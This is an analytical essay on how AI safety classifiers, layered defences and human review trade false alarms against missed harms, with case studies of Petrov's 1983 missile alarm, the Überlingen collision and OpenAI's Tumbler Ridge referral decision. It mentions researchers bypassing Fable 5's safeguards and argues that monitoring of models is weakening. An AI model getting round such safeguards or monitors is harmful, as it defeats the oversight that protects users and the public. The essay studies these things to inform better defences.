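Operators defend imperfect classifiers as parts of a larger system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the model's trained refusals, classifiers, later analysis of usage, and action against known threats. Anthropic combines its classifiers with access controls, safety training, and monitoring after the fact, and calls the approach "defense in depth". An attacker has to get past every layer, and a later review of the account may catch one who gets past the first. The safety margin offers similar protection,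 because a minor jailbreak may only unlock requests that were probably harmless anyway.

Anthropic also argues that false alarms are worth accepting in order to release a model early. It says the alternative to blocking nearly all biology on Fable 5 was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. A biologist whose question goes to a weaker model is no worse off than if Fable 5 had not been released, and most other users gain. If the weaker model's answer does a tenth as much harm as an outright refusal, the break-even condition allows ten times as many false alarms for each hit.

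Critics first object that the burden falls on people doing legitimate and often protective work. Anthropic concedes much of this. Its explanation of the cyber safeguards says they still block "a large fraction" of low-risk requests that could serve attackers or defenders, and in August the company described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research. Programmes that give verified researchers wider access reduce the problem only for those the company admits.

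A filter can add false alarms without preventing much harm. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. It still trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but, by its own account, wrongly flags more routine coding. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, blocking the technique prevented little harm. The extra false alarms are easier to explain as a condition for restoring access than as a direct gain in safety.

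The second objection is that layers can inspire more confidence than they deserve. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the ability to monitor a model a layer of defence that is "already flailing" and argues that OpenAI plays down how much of that ability has been lost. As the section on theory explained, layers that miss the same cases also protect less than their separate miss rates suggest. Anthropic reports that the internal and external checks in its newer system complement each other, but a combined miss rate on real misuse would be stronger evidence.

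False assurance does the most damage when a company releases a dangerous model only because it has a filter. The right comparison is then with not releasing the model, and every miss counts as a harm that the release made possible. If 1,000 out of a billion requests are dangerous, a filter that stops 95% of those lets 50 through, and one that stops 80% lets 200 through. Ordinary users would not notice the difference, and neither would a company that looked only at its flags and appeals.

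## Single cases in which people followed or overrode a warning

Accounts of single events sometimes show why someone accepted or dismissed a warning, which operating records of flags, bans and appeals rarely do. In 1983 a Soviet officer dismissed a missile alarm, and in 2002 an airline crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the one from their collision-avoidance system. In 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for violent content but did not tell the police, and eight months later that user killed eight people.

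### Stanislav Petrov and the missile alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. Petrov, whose job was to assess such warnings and report to his superiors, told them it was a false alarm.

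He had about five minutes to decide. He explained his reasons years later in interviews, including one with David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999. An American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, so a launch of five made little sense. The satellite system had entered service only the year before, and he didn't trust it. Ground radars showed no missiles, but that was weak evidence because missiles would not have come over the radars' horizon for several more minutes.

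The number of missiles detected could greatly change the chance that an alarm was real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and that the system detected every attack but raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm would then mean about a 9% chance of attack. If only 1 attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms show only a few, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

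Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at about 50-50, so the decision depended on which error was worse. If the attack was real and he reported a false alarm, the Soviet leaders would have lost several of the minutes they had left to respond, though the radars would still have detected the missiles. If the warning was false and he confirmed it, the leaders would have been considering retaliation for an attack that had not happened. They were already on edge because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

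Most of this story comes from people's memories. The Soviet investigation isn't public, and Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log during the alarm. General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed the incident in the 1990s and supported the main points. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

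This account supports the conclusion that Petrov, an operator with relevant knowledge, rightly rejected an automated warning labelled as highly reliable. The popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes well beyond this evidence, because he couldn't launch anything and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to use nuclear weapons would have required confirmation from several systems, including the radars. Russia has an interest in saying so, but the statement plausibly describes how a cautious military would treat a new sensor.

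### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When a collision is close, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend.

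Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in their 2004 report:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on a TCAS instruction |
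| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS called for a climb, but they kept descending, as the controller had instructed. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller. His instruction came first, he sounded urgent, and he could normally see all the traffic in the area. Their flight manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, although it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The BFU found that international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

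The crew didn't know how little the controller could see. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe couldn't reach him after their own system warned them of the conflict. He didn't know about the TCAS instructions, and he didn't take in the report from the Boeing.

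Neither a climb nor a descent was dangerous in itself. The outcome depended on what the other crew did:

| | Tupolev climbs, following TCAS | Tupolev descends, following the controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing descends, following TCAS** | They pass safely | They collide |
| **Boeing stays level, waiting for the controller** | They pass, with less room | They pass, about 1,100 feet apart |

The last figure follows from the altitude of the collision, about 34,900 feet. If both crews had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. If both had followed TCAS, they would have passed with more room. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Everyone therefore needs to know in advance which of two trusted sources takes precedence, since a crew with 36 seconds left can't find out which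 one the other crew has chosen.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to a TCAS instruction, and controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot has reported one.

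There are good reasons to put TCAS ahead of the controller. It coordinates the two aircraft directly and updates about once a second, while the Zurich controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds. A false TCAS instruction usually does little harm, because the aircraft changes altitude briefly and then returns. Ignoring a true one can do far more harm, so it makes sense to obey the warnings even if many are false. A rule requiring Petrov to report every computer warning as a confirmed attack would have been much harder to defend.

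Companies that combine a safety classifier with human review can also decide beforehand which prevails when they disagree. For example, a block on deleting a database could stand until a second person has checked it, while a programmer could immediately override a block on a reversible command. The choice would depend on how much harm each error could do rather than on whether people or software are generally more reliable.

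### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to Associated Press (2026), OpenAI's abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities".

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that the suspect had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages might signal real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

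OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that, based on what it could see in June 2025, OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

The classifier correctly flagged an account that broke the rules on violence, and the human reviewers agreed. It is less certain that the user was already planning an attack, because the shooting happened eight months later. The dispute is about the threshold people then used to decide whether to refer the case. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed that decision, since the case had already reached people who could refer it.

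Automated detection did fail later, when the user opened a second account and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed it. O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. The ban therefore gave less protection than it appeared to, which is a reason not to treat a ban as a substitute for a referral.

The employees had far more time than Petrov or the Tupolev's crew, so they could have asked for specialist advice or reopened the case later. But they probably lacked some important information. According to The Wall Street Journal, police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. If OpenAI had referred the case, the police would have had both the messages and this history, though nobody can say whether they would then have prevented the attack.

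### What OpenAI changed, and what remains in dispute

O'Leary wrote in a letter 16 days after the shooting that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a possible risk of imminent violence. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

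The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so some of it probably came before the shooting. If the criteria had changed by then, reviewing accounts already banned might have led to a referral in time. Osman (2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, asked in March for this kind of review, covering every message flagged in the past year.

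Several official inquiries are under way. The province's chief coroner ordered an inquest in March, which will look at mental health, public safety and how the attacker obtained guns (Depner, *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* also lists the role of AI. Police said in July that their criminal investigation was still active. The provincial privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

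Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI also faces 41 lawsuits in a California federal court, from victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. It argued that the US Constitution's free-speech clause protects conversations with chatbots and that the company had no duty to warn the police, because it is not a licensed psychotherapist. It also said that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

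OpenAI had already argued in September that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The judge scheduled that motion for 17 December, along with a request from The Wall Street Journal's publisher to open the court records. OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed because, it says, releasing it could harm the police investigation. Until a court tests the evidence, outsiders can't judge how strong the signs of danger were in June 2025.

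### What a lower threshold would cost

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police contact causes. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns that if the reporting standard is too low, users could face "police investigations or worse". He adds that a reporting duty would presumably also cover e-mails, text messages and stored documents, and so virtually everything people write.

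OpenAI has typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal report. There is no public count of how many of those referrals were needless. Small changes in human judgement could greatly increase the total. In the earlier example, a very accurate classifier still wrongly flagged 12,000 ChatGPT users a week. If reviewers referred 1% of them, police would receive about 6,200 needless referrals a year, at least 200 times the reported total.

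Those referrals could still be worth making. A correct referral prevents harm only if the police can act on it, so the break-even condition needs one more term. Let s be the share of referrals that concern someone who would otherwise attack, e the chance that the police prevent the attack, B the harm of an attack and C the harm of a needless referral. Referring is worthwhile when

s · e · B > (1 − s) · C

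Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless referral, and the police would prevent one attack in four. Referrals would be worthwhile if at least about 1 in 2,500 identified a real attacker, so the 6,200 needless referrals would be justified if the lower threshold also identified two or three real attackers a year. If an attack were only 1,000 times as bad, the lower threshold would have to identify about 25.

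Nobody knows the real values, and some would change with the threshold. Police who received thousands of referrals, nearly all needless, might respond more slowly to each, as the nurses did with their alarms. Users who feared a police visit might stop describing violent thoughts to a chatbot, or move to an unmonitored service. The harm also varies, since a short phone call is very different from armed officers arriving at the home of someone in a mental-health crisis.

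OpenAI's use of behavioural experts could help more than only lowering the threshold. If experts distinguish fantasy from planning better than ordinary reviewers do, the company could refer more dangerous users without referring more harmless ones. OpenAI could test this by giving experts and reviewers the same past cases, with the outcomes hidden.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Hiding the outcomes would matter, because people judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases in which patients were injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points.

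Anyone reading the Tumbler Ridge messages today has the same disadvantage. The employees' reported objections are better evidence than later opinions because they predate the attack. But we can't tell from news reports how often employees urged referring someone who then did nothing. If they had done so for hundreds of harmless users, their warning about the attacker would have been weaker evidence than it now appears.

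Like Petrov, American officers dismissed false missile warnings in November 1979, after a training exercise entered the live system, and in June 1980, after a computer chip failed. No real attack came, so an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would have had a perfect record. These cases therefore don't show whether the officers would have recognised a real attack.

The same conflict between instructions had arisen before Überlingen. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets were on a collision course, and the crew of one followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, and about 100 people were injured in the evasive manoeuvre. Japan asked for clearer international rules, but they came only after the Überlingen collision. Investigators who study only fatal accidents would miss cases like this one.

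How much a single case can justify depends on the decision. One collision was enough to show that the TCAS rules allowed two competent crews to make incompatible choices, and fixing the rules didn't require knowing how often that happened. But choosing a threshold for police referrals requires data on rates. The review that Solomon requested could provide some of that data by counting the other banned users whom the new criteria would have sent to the police.
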